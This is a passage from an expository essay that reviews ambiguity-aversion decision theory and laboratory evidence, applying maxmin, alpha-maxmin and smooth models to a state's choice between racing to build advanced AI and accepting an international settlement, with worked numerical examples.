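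*Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* (Baillon and Placido, 2019) reports the first experiment on both properties. The idea can be illustrated with an urn that holds ten red balls and ten that are yellow or green in an unknown mix. Suppose someone finds a bet on yellow exactly as good as a known 20% chance of the same prize. If red now wins too, the chance of winning rises by 50 percentage points whatever the mix is, so constant absolute aversion predicts that the person will find the new bet exactly as good as a known 70% chance. Removing the red balls instead doubles the chance of winning on yellow whatever the mix is, so constant relative aversion predicts that the bet will match a known 40% chance.

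They recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam and offered them bets of this kind with a prize of €30. They dropped eight who repeatedly chose options that were plainly worse. On average, the matching chances of the remaining 70 rose by 2 to 4 percentage points more than constant absolute aversion predicts. The table shows how they classified each person, counting average deviations of up to 5% as constant.

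| Type of ambiguity aversion | Increasing | Constant | Decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Relative | 10 | 26 | 34 |

Only 18 people showed constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion, as maxmin and alpha-maxmin require. The exponential smooth model and multiplier preferences both imply that aversion increases as the stakes are scaled up, but only ten people fitted that pattern, and more than three times as many became less averse. Baillon and Placido conclude that researchers should consider smooth models in which φ is neither exponential nor a power function.

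An example of such a function is φ(x) = −1 / (x − 0.3)², which works for expected utilities above 0.3. At the original stakes, a state with this φ values the race at about 0.57, so it accepts the settlement worth 0.6. When the stakes grow tenfold, it values the race at about 6.15, more than the settlement's 6, so it races. The exponential state moved the other way. The argument that the enormous stakes of advanced AI make ambiguity aversion a stronger reason to settle therefore depends on an assumption about φ, and the little evidence available tends to go against that assumption.

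The evidence is limited, though. Half the participants were close to neutral towards ambiguity, so their choices provide little evidence of how aversion changes. Baillon and Placido also had to allow for people's tendency to misjudge known probabilities, which can look like a change in ambiguity aversion. They estimated that this would distort most of their tests by less than 5%, and they left the most vulnerable comparisons out of the classification. All the bets were for the same €30, with chances that differed by a factor of two or three, so they provide very little basis for conclusions about a race between great powers.

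It also matters whether being better off is measured in utility or in money. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues measure it in money. For a risk-averse person whose attitude to risk doesn't depend on wealth, extra money multiplies utilities instead of adding to them. Baillon and Placido found 22 such people. Measured in money, ten became more averse to ambiguity as they got richer, nine didn't change and three became less averse.

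Cherbonnier and Gollier (2011), in *Decreasing aversion under ambiguity*, asked when people who become richer will still accept every uncertain option they would have accepted before. Under alpha-maxmin, this depends only on whether their risk aversion falls with wealth, whatever the value of α. Under the smooth model, the utility function transformed by φ must show risk aversion that falls with wealth. So if a rich state is more willing to race than a poor one, the reason may be that it can better bear a known risk, and the two may have the same attitude to ambiguity.

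### The case for expected utility

When the rules disagree, someone has to choose between them. Savage's argument for expected utility rests on the sure-thing principle. The choices most people make in Ellsberg's problems violate it, and many theorists have concluded that the principle is too demanding. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that these violations seem reasonable only because Ellsberg's choices are one-off, and that in a series of linked decisions the same preferences lead to behaviour most economists would call absurd.

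*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), the earlier version of their essay, calls a choice rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained its implications without adding new facts. In one example, about sunk costs, an urn holds 120 balls, with 40 black and 80 red or yellow in an unknown mix. A person can pay $3 for a bet that pays $10 if the ball drawn is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, they bet on black or red for $10.

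Suppose the person follows maxmin and utility is proportional to money. If they buy the yellow prize, the best plan is to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two-thirds. This plan is worth $6.67, or $3.67 after the $3 cost. If they don't buy it, the best plan is to bet on black, which has a known chance of one third and is worth $3.33. So at a price of $3 they buy and plan to bet on red, but at $4 they don't buy and plan to bet on black. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations are identical apart from money already spent. If they keep to their plans, the colour they bet on depends on whether they spent that money.

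A version of the running example shows what can happen when they don't keep to their plans. Suppose the rival is equally likely to have chosen either of two designs for its AI. The state has a 0.9 chance of winning against one design and a 0.5 chance against the other, but it doesn't know which is which. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.7, with no ambiguity, so a maxmin state prefers racing to a settlement worth 0.6. Now suppose an intelligence report identifies the rival's design. The state still doesn't know whether its chance against that design is 0.9 or 0.5, so the race is now worth 0.5 under maxmin, and the state prefers to settle.

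Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider three ways of handling such a reversal, and each has a cost.

- A naive state doesn't see the reversal coming. It turns down the settlement at 0.6, reads the report and then accepts a worse one at 0.59, although it could have had 0.6 for certain.
- A sophisticated state foresees the reversal and refuses to read the report. It would give up as much as 0.1 in utility to stay ignorant.
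- A state can also force itself to keep to its plan by discarding any prior that would change its mind. What it believes after reading the report then depends on what it had already decided to do.

A defender of maxmin can add priors to the set instead. If the set also includes a 0.5 chance of winning against both designs, the race is worth 0.5 from the start. The state then settles straight away and has no reason to avoid the report. But it must act as if its overall chance of winning could be 0.5, even though it knows the chance is 0.7.

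Expected utility has none of these problems. With equal weights, the race is worth 0.7 before and after the report. Multiplier preferences also avoid these problems as long as nobody offers the state lotteries with known odds, because they then imply the same choices as a more risk-averse version of expected utility. So the rule that is most sensitive to larger stakes also best withstands this objection.

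If φ is a power function, past losses can change the choice. A state with γ = 5 would race if victory were worth 2, the settlement 1.6 and defeat 1. If it had already wasted 1 on a failed project, the outcomes would be worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and it would settle. Al-Najjar and Weinstein count this as letting a sunk cost affect the choice, and by that standard many of Baillon and Placido's participants were irrational. That seems harsh, since economists routinely accept that people take fewer risks after losing money.

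Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people avoid ambiguous bets out of habit. In everyday life, whoever offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them in their own favour, so avoiding it is sensible. People keep the habit in laboratories, where nobody can manipulate the urn. An AI race is much more like everyday life, because a rival can steal research, sabotage data centres or hide its progress to lower the other side's chances. On this account, some caution about the odds is justified because of the rival's behaviour, which a government can analyse with game theory and ordinary probabilities.

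### Where would the probabilities come from?

Gilboa and Marinacci's survey cites the critique without answering it point by point. Their defence of ambiguity-sensitive rules starts from a different complaint, that Savage's axioms require people to have a probability but don't specify which one. They argue that good reasons for a particular probability should convince other people too, and they ask why anyone without such reasons should base a weighty decision on an arbitrary number. They regard admitting ignorance as more rational than pretending to know, and they apply this explicitly to leaders deciding on military action.

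Estimates can differ widely even when data are plentiful. Five online calculators of heart disease risk produced estimates from 25% to 53% for the same imaginary 70-year-old smoker. Medicine has records of many similar patients, whereas an AI race has no earlier cases.

Gilboa and Marinacci also answer Raiffa's coin-flip argument, which they say relies on the symmetry of the urn. They argue that in most real problems, people know too much to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but not enough to settle on one set of probabilities.

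The disagreement is about a century old. John Maynard Keynes wrote of the prospect of a European war that "we simply do not know". Economists often attach Frank Knight's name to unmeasurable uncertainty, but his view was closer to Savage's. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight expected people to form estimates anyway, and that he thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty made no difference to conduct when only a single event was at issue.

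In the running example, whether expected utility favours racing does depend on an arbitrary number, the weight w that the state puts on odds of 0.9. The race is worth 0.5 + 0.4w, which exceeds the 0.6 from settling only when w is above 25%. Expected utility favours racing here because the state sets w at 50%. A state that set w at 20% would settle even if it were not averse to ambiguity.

For this one choice, a weight of 25% on the better odds has the same effect as an α of 0.75. The two rules differ when the state also considers a bet that pays 1 if the race fails. Under expected utility, the state keeps the same weights and values the bet at 0.4. Under alpha-maxmin, it moves the larger weight to the better odds, because those are worse for this bet, and values it at 0.2. Expected utility requires the state to use the same weights for both bets, but it doesn't determine how pessimistic those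 weights should be.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein largely accept this. In their *Rejoinder* (2009) to commentators, they grant that the Bayesian method, which represents all uncertainty by probabilities, doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. But they deny that a taste for avoiding ambiguity fills the gap. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with them that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but still thinks ambiguity calls for a different kind of decision. In his view, a rational person looks for options that hold up reasonably well across the possible probabilities, and doesn't avoid ambiguity for its own sake. Which option is robust can depend on the alternatives, so Nehring accepts some violations of the usual consistency conditions.

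The objections about linked choices and the complaint about arbitrary probabilities are both serious, but they apply to different parts of the decision. Linked choices matter in an AI race because a government will receive new intelligence and reconsider its position many times. A government could first ask its advisers whether they can defend a weight on the better odds that is clearly above or clearly below 25%. If they can, expected utility gives an answer and the government has little reason to consult another rule. If their defensible weights fall on both sides of 25%, the axioms don't decide the matter, and caution is a legitimate reason to settle. Before signing, the government should then check whether it would still want the settlement after reading the next intelligence report.

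## When more ambiguity aversion does not favour settlement

Under the smooth model, more ambiguity aversion can move a state from racing to a settlement whose outcome is certain, but never from settling to racing. The same is true under the other rules, because of how economists define "more ambiguity-averse". This result can fail if the settlement's outcome is uncertain or the state can choose how hard to race.

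### What the definition covers

Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, apply the comparison used in the smooth model to a wide class of decision rules. Anyone who prefers a sure outcome, such as a guaranteed settlement, to an uncertain option must still prefer it if they become more ambiguity-averse. The comparison holds utilities fixed because risk aversion could otherwise be mistaken for ambiguity aversion.

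For a maxmin chooser, more ambiguity aversion means that the set of priors C expands. For the other two rules, it still means a higher α or a more concave φ, with beliefs unchanged.

*The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) helps to explain why maxmin is so cautious. It proves that if a state has one expected-utility adviser for each prior in C, maxmin is the least ambiguity-averse rule that is at least as averse as every adviser. A maxmin state therefore turns down a race in favour of a sure settlement whenever any adviser would. If the settlement is uncertain, though, some adviser may be just as pessimistic about it, and the definition of "more ambiguity-averse" doesn't cover choices between two uncertain options.

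### A settlement that might not hold

Suppose the settlement is worth 0.8 if the rival honours it and 0 if the rival cheats. The state thinks the chance of compliance lies between 0.6 and 1, so the settlement's expected utility lies between 0.48 and 0.80. The state knows its own laboratories well and puts its chance of winning a race between 0.54 and 0.66. Victory is still worth 1 and defeat 0. The table compares the two options, with expected utility using the midpoint of each range. (All the race and settlement calculations here are illustrative.)

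| Rule | Value of settling | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.64 | 0.60 | settle |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.6 | 0.608 | 0.588 | settle |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.8 | 0.544 | 0.564 | race |
| Maxmin | 0.48 | 0.54 | race |

The switching point is α = 0.7, and the more pessimistic states now race. The smooth model gives the same pattern. With half the weight at each end of both ranges, a state settles if θ is below about 3.9 and races if it is higher.

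Better inspections could reverse this. If they convinced the state that the chance of compliance was at least 0.7, the settlement would be worth at least 0.56 and even a maxmin state would sign. Without better inspections, the rival would have to offer a settlement worth more than 0.9 if honoured, rather than 0.8, to get the same state to sign.

Some evidence suggests that ambiguity aversion can lead people to choose an uncertain option they know well. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) describes a study of household portfolios by Dimmock, Kouwenberg, Mitchell and Peijnenburg. More ambiguity-averse households were less likely to own stocks, particularly foreign stocks, but more likely to own stock in their employer. A government might similarly feel surer of its own laboratories than of a rival's promises. However, the household evidence is only a correlation, and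 stock in one's employer is a risky investment.

### Which option varies less

The general condition extends the earlier alpha-maxmin formula for the race. If c is the midpoint of an option's possible expected utilities and d is half the width of their range, the option is worth

c − (2α − 1) × d

Raising α by 0.1 lowers this value by 0.2 × d, so it hurts the option with the wider range more. For the settlement c is 0.64 and d is 0.16, and for the race c is 0.60 and d is 0.06. Setting the two values equal gives

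α = 1/2 + (0.64 − 0.60) / [2 × (0.16 − 0.06)] = 0.7

Greater aversion therefore favours the option whose expected utility varies less across the priors. A settlement with a certain outcome has a d of zero, so greater aversion always favours it.

A wider range doesn't guarantee that anyone will switch. Jewitt and Mukerji (2011), in *Ordering Ambiguous Acts*, give the example of two urns of 100 balls, one with between 30 and 70 red balls and the other with between 60 and 80. Anyone betting on red would choose the second urn, whatever their α. But if a win is worth 1, someone with α = 1/2 would need a bonus of 0.2 to accept the first urn, and a maxmin chooser would need 0.3. Jewitt and Mukerji define one option as more ambiguous than another if the compensation needed to accept it rises with ambiguity aversion. Greater ambiguity aversion changes the choice only if one option has both the lower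 worst case and the higher best case, as the uncertain settlement does.

Under the smooth model, the choice depends on the weights the state gives to the possible values, as well as on the width of their range. Suppose the state is 99% sure that the settlement has an expected utility of 0.59 and gives 1% weight to 0.48. The race is equally likely to be worth 0.54 or 0.66. A state with θ below about 6.6 races, because the race is better on average. Between 6.6 and about 64 it settles, because the settlement is almost certain to be worth 0.59. Above 64 it races again, because the 1% chance that the settlement is worth only 0.48 matters more to it than the 50% chance that the race is worth only 0.54.

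Jewitt and Mukerji's condition for the smooth model rules out such double reversals. For each level of expected utility, it compares the total weight on priors that put one option at or below that level with the same total for the other option. If the totals cross only once as the level rises, more ambiguity aversion can change the choice in only one direction. The 99% example does not meet this condition because the totals cross twice.

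Multiplier preferences can fail to reflect the difference in ambiguity between settling and racing at all. Suppose the reference prior gives an 80% chance of compliance and a 60% chance of winning the race, but the state is less sure of the 80%. At λ = 1, settling is worth 0.58 and racing 0.48. The state also settles at every other λ, because the settlement has the higher average and less spread-out outcomes. The rule doesn't account for how sure the state is of each probability.

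### When the set of priors expands

An option that appeals to risk-averse people can still become less attractive as ambiguity aversion rises. In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) call one action safer than another if greater risk aversion always expands the set of beliefs at which people prefer the first. They proved that this happens when the first action has less at stake. Its payoff when it is the right choice is no higher than the other action's payoff when that is right, and its payoff when it is the wrong choice is no lower than the other's when that is wrong.

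Suppose a state may be ahead of its rival or behind. Racing is worth 1 if the state is ahead and 0 if it is behind. Settling is worth 0.8 if the state is behind, because a confident rival keeps its word, but only 0.3 if the state is ahead, because a desperate rival cheats. Settling is the safer action in Pease and Whitmeyer's sense. An expected-utility state settles if its chance of being ahead is below about 53%. If the state becomes more risk-averse, so that it values each outcome at the square root of its former utility, this threshold rises to about 66%.

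A maxmin state that puts its chance of being ahead between 0.45 and 0.50 values the race at 0.45 and the settlement at 0.55, their worst cases, so it settles. If the range widens to 0.45 to 0.75, the race is still worth 0.45, but the settlement falls to 0.425 because cheating is likelier when the state is ahead. The state then races. By the usual definition, the state with the wider range is more ambiguity-averse.

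Pease and Whitmeyer point out this possibility and conclude that their notion of safety doesn't carry over to maxmin. It does carry over to the smooth model if one compares expected utilities under each prior instead of payoffs in each situation. In the example, the settlement then fails the test because its expected utility under its worst prior is 0.425, while the race's is 0.45 under its worst prior.

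The direction in which the range expands matters. If it widened evenly from 0.5 to 0.25–0.75, the value of racing would fall to 0.25 and the state would still settle. One could also object that a state which adds only favourable odds to its range has changed its beliefs, not its attitude to ambiguity. Maxmin cannot resolve this objection because it represents beliefs and attitude with the same set.

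### Choosing how hard to race

A state may also divide its effort between racing and a safe alternative. More ambiguity-averse states often race less, as one would expect. Suppose a state with resources of 1 stakes a share x on a race, gaining x if the race succeeds and losing x if it fails. Utility is the logarithm of final resources, and the chance of success is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal weight on each. An expected-utility state stakes 40%, a smooth state with θ = 5 stakes about 23%, one with θ = 20 stakes about 11%, and a maxmin state stakes nothing.

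The smooth state never stops racing entirely. In *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices*, Gollier (2011) studied a similar choice between a safe asset and an uncertain one. If the uncertain asset has the higher average return, a smooth investor always holds some of it, however averse to ambiguity. A maxmin investor can choose to hold none. In *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity* (2014), an investor who is unsure of an asset's average return holds less of it as the range of possible averages widens, and none once the range exceeds a critical width.

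Gollier's main finding is that more ambiguity aversion can also increase exposure. For example, a state chooses an effort x between 0 and 1 in a race that fails with a known probability of 0.2. If the race fails, the state loses x. If it succeeds, the state gains 2x under one prior and only x under the other, and it puts 80% of its weight on the first prior. The state needs a total gain of 1, perhaps the capability to deter its rival, so its utility equals its gain up to 1 and stays flat beyond that.

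Under the high-yield prior, an effort of one half reaches the target, and any further effort only adds to the loss if the race fails. Under the low-yield prior, every unit of effort up to 1 is worthwhile, with an expected benefit of 0.6. For efforts above one half, the expected utilities are

High yield: 0.8 − 0.2x

Low yield: 0.6x

| Degree of ambiguity aversion | Effort |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 |
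| Smooth, θ = 1 | 0.64 |
| Smooth, θ = 2 | 0.82 |
| Smooth, θ = 6.1 | 0.94 |
| Maxmin | 1.00 |

The more the state dislikes ambiguity, the harder it races. Gollier explains this by showing that an ambiguity-averse chooser picks the same exposure as an expected-utility chooser with more pessimistic beliefs, who puts extra weight on the priors under which the chosen plan does badly. Pessimism implies a lower return, which makes each unit of effort less rewarding but also leaves the state further from its target, so extra gains are more valuable. Gollier compares this to a Giffen good, a staple food that poor families buy more of when its price rises because they can no longer afford better food.

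Gollier's example has two possible distributions of returns with the same average, and the investor gives 5% weight to the riskier one. The investor's utility rises more slowly above a certain level of wealth. The best holding of the uncertain asset is 1 until the measure of ambiguity aversion reaches about 20. It then rises to about 1.2 at 50 and approaches 4/3 as aversion grows without limit.

Gollier also found conditions that rule this out. The easiest to check is the monotone likelihood ratio order. It holds if, for every pair of priors, the ratio of each return's probability under the better prior to its probability under the worse one never falls as returns rise. More ambiguity aversion then never increases a risk-averse chooser's exposure. In the example with odds of 0.5 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.2 for failure and 1.8 for success, so the condition holds. In the example with the target,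 the ratio is 1 for failure, 0 for the low yield and infinite for the high yield, so the condition fails.

A race with fixed prizes for success and failure always meets the condition, because the priors can differ only in the chance of success. The condition can fail when the state is unsure how much a successful race would yield, which is a realistic doubt about advanced AI, but the state must also care much less about gains beyond some level. Gollier regards the perverse effect as rare and notes that the existing numerical studies all found the ordinary effect.

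Gollier also considers an investor who must pay a fixed cost to enter the market. More ambiguity aversion can then only discourage entry, because it lowers the value of every possible holding relative to staying out, which has a certain payoff. In the example with the target, a more ambiguity-averse state would be less willing to enter the race but would race harder if it did enter.

### Does pessimism always reduce demand?

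Heal and Lucchetta (2026), in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, appear to contradict Gollier. They say they can show, without the likelihood-ratio condition, that more ambiguity aversion lowers the demand for an uncertain asset. Their proof concerns a continuous range of models ordered from bad to good. It shows that ambiguity aversion moves weight from the good models to the bad ones, which lowers the value of any payoff that rises with the quality of the model.

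Both steps are sound, but neither is about demand. Gollier's paper already contains the shift in weight, which needs no special condition. The likelihood-ratio condition instead restricts the returns under each prior. In the example with the target, greater aversion moves weight from the high-yield prior to the low-yield one, as Heal and Lucchetta's theorem implies, and effort rises.

Heal and Lucchetta's argument has a gap where it moves from a lower valuation to a smaller holding. Their quoted condition for the best holding compares average returns with the safe return, but leaves out how much the chooser values an extra unit of gain. If that value is constant, more pessimistic beliefs do reduce demand. In Gollier's condition, it varies with the outcome, so a prior that is worse overall can still make extra exposure more worthwhile. Heal and Lucchetta's result therefore supports the usual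 conclusion for a state deciding whether to accept a fixed race, but doesn't rule out Gollier's exception for a state deciding how hard to race.

### Racing as a hedge

An ambiguity-averse state may also race a little because the settlement could fail. In the earlier example, the settlement is worth between 0.48 and 0.80 and the race between 0.54 and 0.66. We now assume that both values depend on the rival's strength, since a weak rival is easier to beat but more tempted to cheat. We also assume that a state which puts a share x of its effort into racing gets x times the race's expected utility plus 1 − x times the settlement's.

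| | Weak rival | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Race only | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Settle only | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Half of each | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The half-and-half plan has a better worst case than either pure option. With equal weights on the two priors, it averages 0.62, compared with 0.64 for settling, so a state that maximises expected utility would not choose it. A maxmin state chooses the share that makes both columns equal, about 73% racing, and gets 0.61 under either prior. Ambiguity-averse rules favour such mixtures because the prior that is bad for one part is good for the other, so mixing brings the expected utilities under the two priors closer together.

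When states can hedge, moderate ones start racing at a lower θ and extreme ones race less. A smooth state that must choose one option settles until θ reaches 3.9. If it can split its effort, it starts to race at a θ of about 1.15, and at θ = 3 it puts about 45% of its effort into racing. A very averse state, which would otherwise put all its effort into racing, holds back about a quarter.

Splitting would not work as a hedge if a strong rival were both harder to beat and more likely to cheat, because the same prior would then be the worst for both the race and the settlement. A maxmin state would put everything into the race, whose worst case would be 0.54. Jewitt and Mukerji proved a general version for bets on two events. Alpha-maxmin choosers, whatever their α and whichever of the priors they take seriously, never gain from mixing two equally attractive bets if and only if the chances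 of the two events rise and fall together across the priors. Jewitt and Mukerji's example of such a pair is bets on the American and British stock markets, whereas bets on a stock market and a boxing match would offer a hedge.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions require this taste for hedging, known as uncertainty aversion. Schmeidler also used it to define ambiguity aversion. Ghirardato and Marinacci think it captures more than aversion to ambiguity, which is one reason they compare uncertain options only with sure ones.

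A settlement may not permit the hedge either. The draft international agreement described at the start would prohibit research leading towards superintelligence, so a state that kept even a small racing programme would breach it. The state would have to hide the programme, and a rival that suspected one would be less likely to honour the settlement.

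## Laboratory experiments: how ambiguity-averse are people?

In the running example, the odds lie between 0.5 and 0.9 and the settlement is worth 0.6. Only fairly strong ambiguity aversion then leads a state to settle, with α above 0.75 under alpha-maxmin or θ above about 6.1 under the smooth model. Experiments with small sums of money suggest that most people are well below both thresholds. People also differ widely in these experiments, and no single rule describes everyone.

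### Three accounts, one known chance

*Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. In each of 50 rounds, participants spent a budget on tokens in three accounts, at prices that changed from round to round. The computer then selected one account, and only the tokens in that account counted, at 50 cents each. One account had a known one-third chance of selection. The other two had a combined chance of two-thirds, but participants did not know how it was split between them. Each participant was paid the earnings from one randomly chosen round.

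Participants could decide how much ambiguity to face. Someone who put 40 tokens in each ambiguous account had a known two-thirds chance of earning 40 tokens, however that chance was split between the two accounts. If they instead put 70 in one and 10 in the other, their chances of earning each amount depended on the unknown split.

Ordinary caution about risk also leads people to even out their holdings, but it does so for every pair of accounts. Ahn and colleagues therefore compared the pairs, leaving out portfolios that avoided all risk or put everything in one account. Participants held nearly equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts 32% of the time, compared with 26% and 28% for the two pairs that included the known account. The difference suggests ambiguity aversion, but it is small.

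Fitting a rule to someone's choices makes sense only if the choices are reasonably consistent with each other. The usual consistency score is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied so that no contradictions remain. A score of 1 means the original choices had no contradictions. The average score was 0.945, and 127 of the 154 participants scored above 0.90.

Ahn and colleagues then estimated a rule with separate measures of risk aversion, ambiguity attitude and general pessimism, meaning a tendency to overweight low payoffs whether or not their probabilities are known. They could not reject expected utility for 64.3% of participants. They classified 10.4% as ambiguity-averse, 2.6% as ambiguity-seeking and 24.7% as generally pessimistic or optimistic. Failing to reject expected utility doesn't prove that people follow it, since a mild aversion can go undetected in 50 noisy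 choices.

### An alpha just above one half

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed the same choices without assuming a particular shape for utility. They scored each rule by how much a participant's budgets had to shrink before the choices fitted it. A score closer to 1 means less shrinking and a better fit.

| Rule | Participants scoring above 0.85 | Participants scoring above 0.90 |
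|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% |
| Single probability | 66.2% | 44.8% |
| Kinked rule | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Better of the last two for each person | 74.0% | 50.0% |
| Upper limit for rules with several priors | 83.1% | 68.2% |

Under the single-probability rule, a person treats each account as having a one-third chance of paying but need not weigh the payoffs as expected utility does. Under the kinked rule, a person gives extra weight either to whichever ambiguous account would pay less or to whichever would pay more. Alpha-maxmin takes this form in the experiment. The kinked rule is named for the kink in a graph of the person's preferences where the two ambiguous holdings are equal. Because of this kink, an ambiguity-averse person will hold equal amounts of the two over a range of prices.

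The kinked rule fitted 42.9% of participants better, the single-probability rule fitted 44.8% better, and the two tied for the rest. The average best-fitting α was just above 1/2. Few participants had a best-fitting α below 0.45, and nearly all had one below 0.65.

People in the single-probability group are neutral towards ambiguity, but they can still be cautious. A state of this kind might treat a 0.7 chance of winning as though it were 0.58 and settle for 0.6. Like a risk-averse state, it would still settle if it had proof that the odds were 0.7.

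Dembo and colleagues also compared the results with those of an otherwise identical experiment in which 168 people knew that every account had a one-third chance. Expected utility fitted people's choices about equally well in both experiments, but rules with several priors could explain more of the departures from it when people did not know the odds. This difference was larger for the real participants than for simulated ones who followed a single probability with random errors, which suggests that some of the ambiguity aversion is genuine.

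These values of α assume that participants considered every possible split of the two-thirds. Choices alone are not enough to determine both α and the set of priors. For example, an α of 0.55 with chances from 0 to 0.67 predicts the same choices as an α of 1 with chances from 0.30 to 0.37.

### Do people value splitting a bet?

Epstein disagreed with Klibanoff and colleagues about whether an ambiguity-averse person should value splitting a stake between two independent unknowns. In *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2019) ran an experiment on this question with 97 students at Tilburg University.

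The students valued bets on a card drawn from a ten-card deck with five black cards and five red ones. Either one or four of the black cards were spades, and either one or four of the red cards were hearts. One bet paid €20 for a spade and another paid €20 for a heart. A mixed bet paid €20 if the card was either of those suits and a die then came up even.

In one condition, two separate draws from a bag of numbered balls set the number of spades and the number of hearts. The students weren't told the proportions in the bag. The chance of winning was 10% or 40% for either single-suit bet, and 10%, 25% or 40% for the mixed bet. Under alpha-maxmin, all three bets have the same value because their worst and best cases are the same. Under the smooth model, an ambiguity-averse person prefers the mixed bet because its chance of winning varies less.

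In the other condition, a single draw set both numbers, so the deck had either one spade and one heart or four of each. All three bets had the same chance of winning, either 10% or 40%, so both rules predict indifference. This condition served as a control, because any preference for the mixed bet must have another cause, such as enjoying the die roll.

A separate pair of bets, one with known odds and one with unknown odds, identified 31 students as ambiguity-averse, 50 as neutral and 16 as ambiguity-seeking. On average, the ambiguity-averse students valued the mixed bet at €1.06 more than the single-suit bets with two draws, but only €0.12 more with one draw. With two draws, 21 of the 31 valued the mixed bet more highly, as the smooth model predicts, and three valued both kinds of bet equally, as alpha-maxmin predicts. The other seven valued the mixed bet less.

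The evidence from ambiguity-seeking students is weaker. The smooth model predicts that they will value the mixed bet less than the single-suit bets, but nine of the 16 valued it more. Cubitt and colleagues also combined the 47 students who were averse or seeking and subtracted each person's result in the control condition. Even when they counted differences of up to €0.20 as zero, 57% of the students differed in the direction the smooth model predicts, and 17% showed no difference. Random answers would match each prediction about a third of the time.

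This supports the smooth model for people who dislike ambiguity, but the portfolio experiment supports the kinked rule. Some of its participants held almost exactly equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts even when the prices differed, which the kinked rule predicts but which should almost never happen under the smooth model. An analyst who uses either rule to represent a government will therefore miss some of the behavior seen in real people.

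In a follow-up experiment, Cubitt and colleagues repeated the procedure with 86 students but told them that the bag held equal numbers of the two kinds of ball. All the odds were now known, and the two bets used to classify people had the same chance of winning, but 36 students still valued them differently. Some of what researchers record as an attitude to ambiguity may therefore be difficulty in combining probabilities. A government's analysts could correct that mistake by calculating the odds, which would not remove a real dislike of unknown odds.

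### Machina's examples

In 2009, the economist Mark Machina published examples that pose problems for both rules. In a version of one example, an urn holds 20 balls. Ten are marked A or B and ten are marked C or D, with both mixes unknown. The table gives the utility of each bet.

| Bet | A | B | C | D | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
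| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Bet 1 depends on both unknown mixes, while bet 2 depends only on the mix of C and D. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) describes the intuition that people avoid bets like bet 1 because more ambiguous events affect their payoff. Alpha-maxmin can't reproduce this preference because the two bets have the same lowest and highest expected utilities, so it ranks them equally for every α.

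The smooth model predicts the opposite preference. If the two mixes are independent and neither is skewed towards one letter, a bad mix of A and B in bet 1 may coincide with a good mix of C and D, so expected utility varies less than in bet 2. An ambiguity-averse person should therefore choose bet 1.

Aurélien Baillon, Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido showed in 2011 that Machina's examples contradict maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model. Ahn and colleagues report that they also confirmed this in the laboratory. The result is hard to reconcile with the card experiment, where most ambiguity-averse students liked a bet spread over two independent unknowns. It also casts doubt on the smooth model's implication that a second, independent research programme makes racing more attractive to an ambiguity-averse government, since its leaders might see the second programme only as another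 thing they don't understand.

### Measuring theta

To estimate θ, researchers also need the weights people put on the priors. Ahn and colleagues assumed equal weights on every possible split. In *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) estimated each person's weights instead.

Their 88 participants, also at Tilburg, valued bets that paid €16 if a ball of a chosen colour came out of a bag. The bag held either seven orange balls and three blue or the reverse, depending on a hidden draw from a second bag. Each person looked briefly and privately into the second bag, which gave them partial information about which mix was more likely. This is closer to a government's position than complete ignorance is, because intelligence reports are also incomplete and differ between readers.

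The median θ was 0.079, with utility measured roughly in euros. On a scale where the prize is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, this value converts to about 1.1, far below the switching point of 6.1. The conversion is illustrative and uses the median estimate of risk aversion.

Cubitt and colleagues also reported an ambiguity premium, the amount by which ambiguity aversion lowers the value a person puts on a bet. The median was 7% of the bet's expected value, about as large as the effect of risk aversion. A survey by Trautmann and van de Kuilen found an average premium of about 14% in earlier experiments with Ellsberg's two urns. Most of those experiments did not measure pessimism about the unknown urn separately, so it may account for part of the 14%.

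Estimating the weights instead of assuming they were equal changed the premium by at least five percentage points for 31 of the 84 people in the analysis. An outsider who assumed that a government gave equal weight to good and bad odds could misjudge its ambiguity aversion by as much.

The share of people who seem averse to ambiguity depends on how researchers test for it. In 2007, Yoram Halevy used four urns to compare several rules on the same people. He found participants who fitted each rule, but only about 20% were neutral towards ambiguity, a far smaller share than the 50 out of 97 in the card experiment. In 2013, Anna Conte and John Hey fitted expected utility, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model to each of their participants. But they used lotteries with known odds at both stages, and Cubitt and colleagues point out that an ambiguity-averse person who follows the smooth model might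 treat such lotteries just as someone who follows expected utility would.

### What the measurements imply for the race

The next table applies these measurements to the running example. Under expected utility, the race is worth 0.70. The calculations are illustrative and assume that a state would be as ambiguity-averse as a participant in an experiment.

| Measurement | Value of racing | Reduction |
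|---|---|---|
| α = 0.55, close to the best fit on average | 0.680 | 0.020 |
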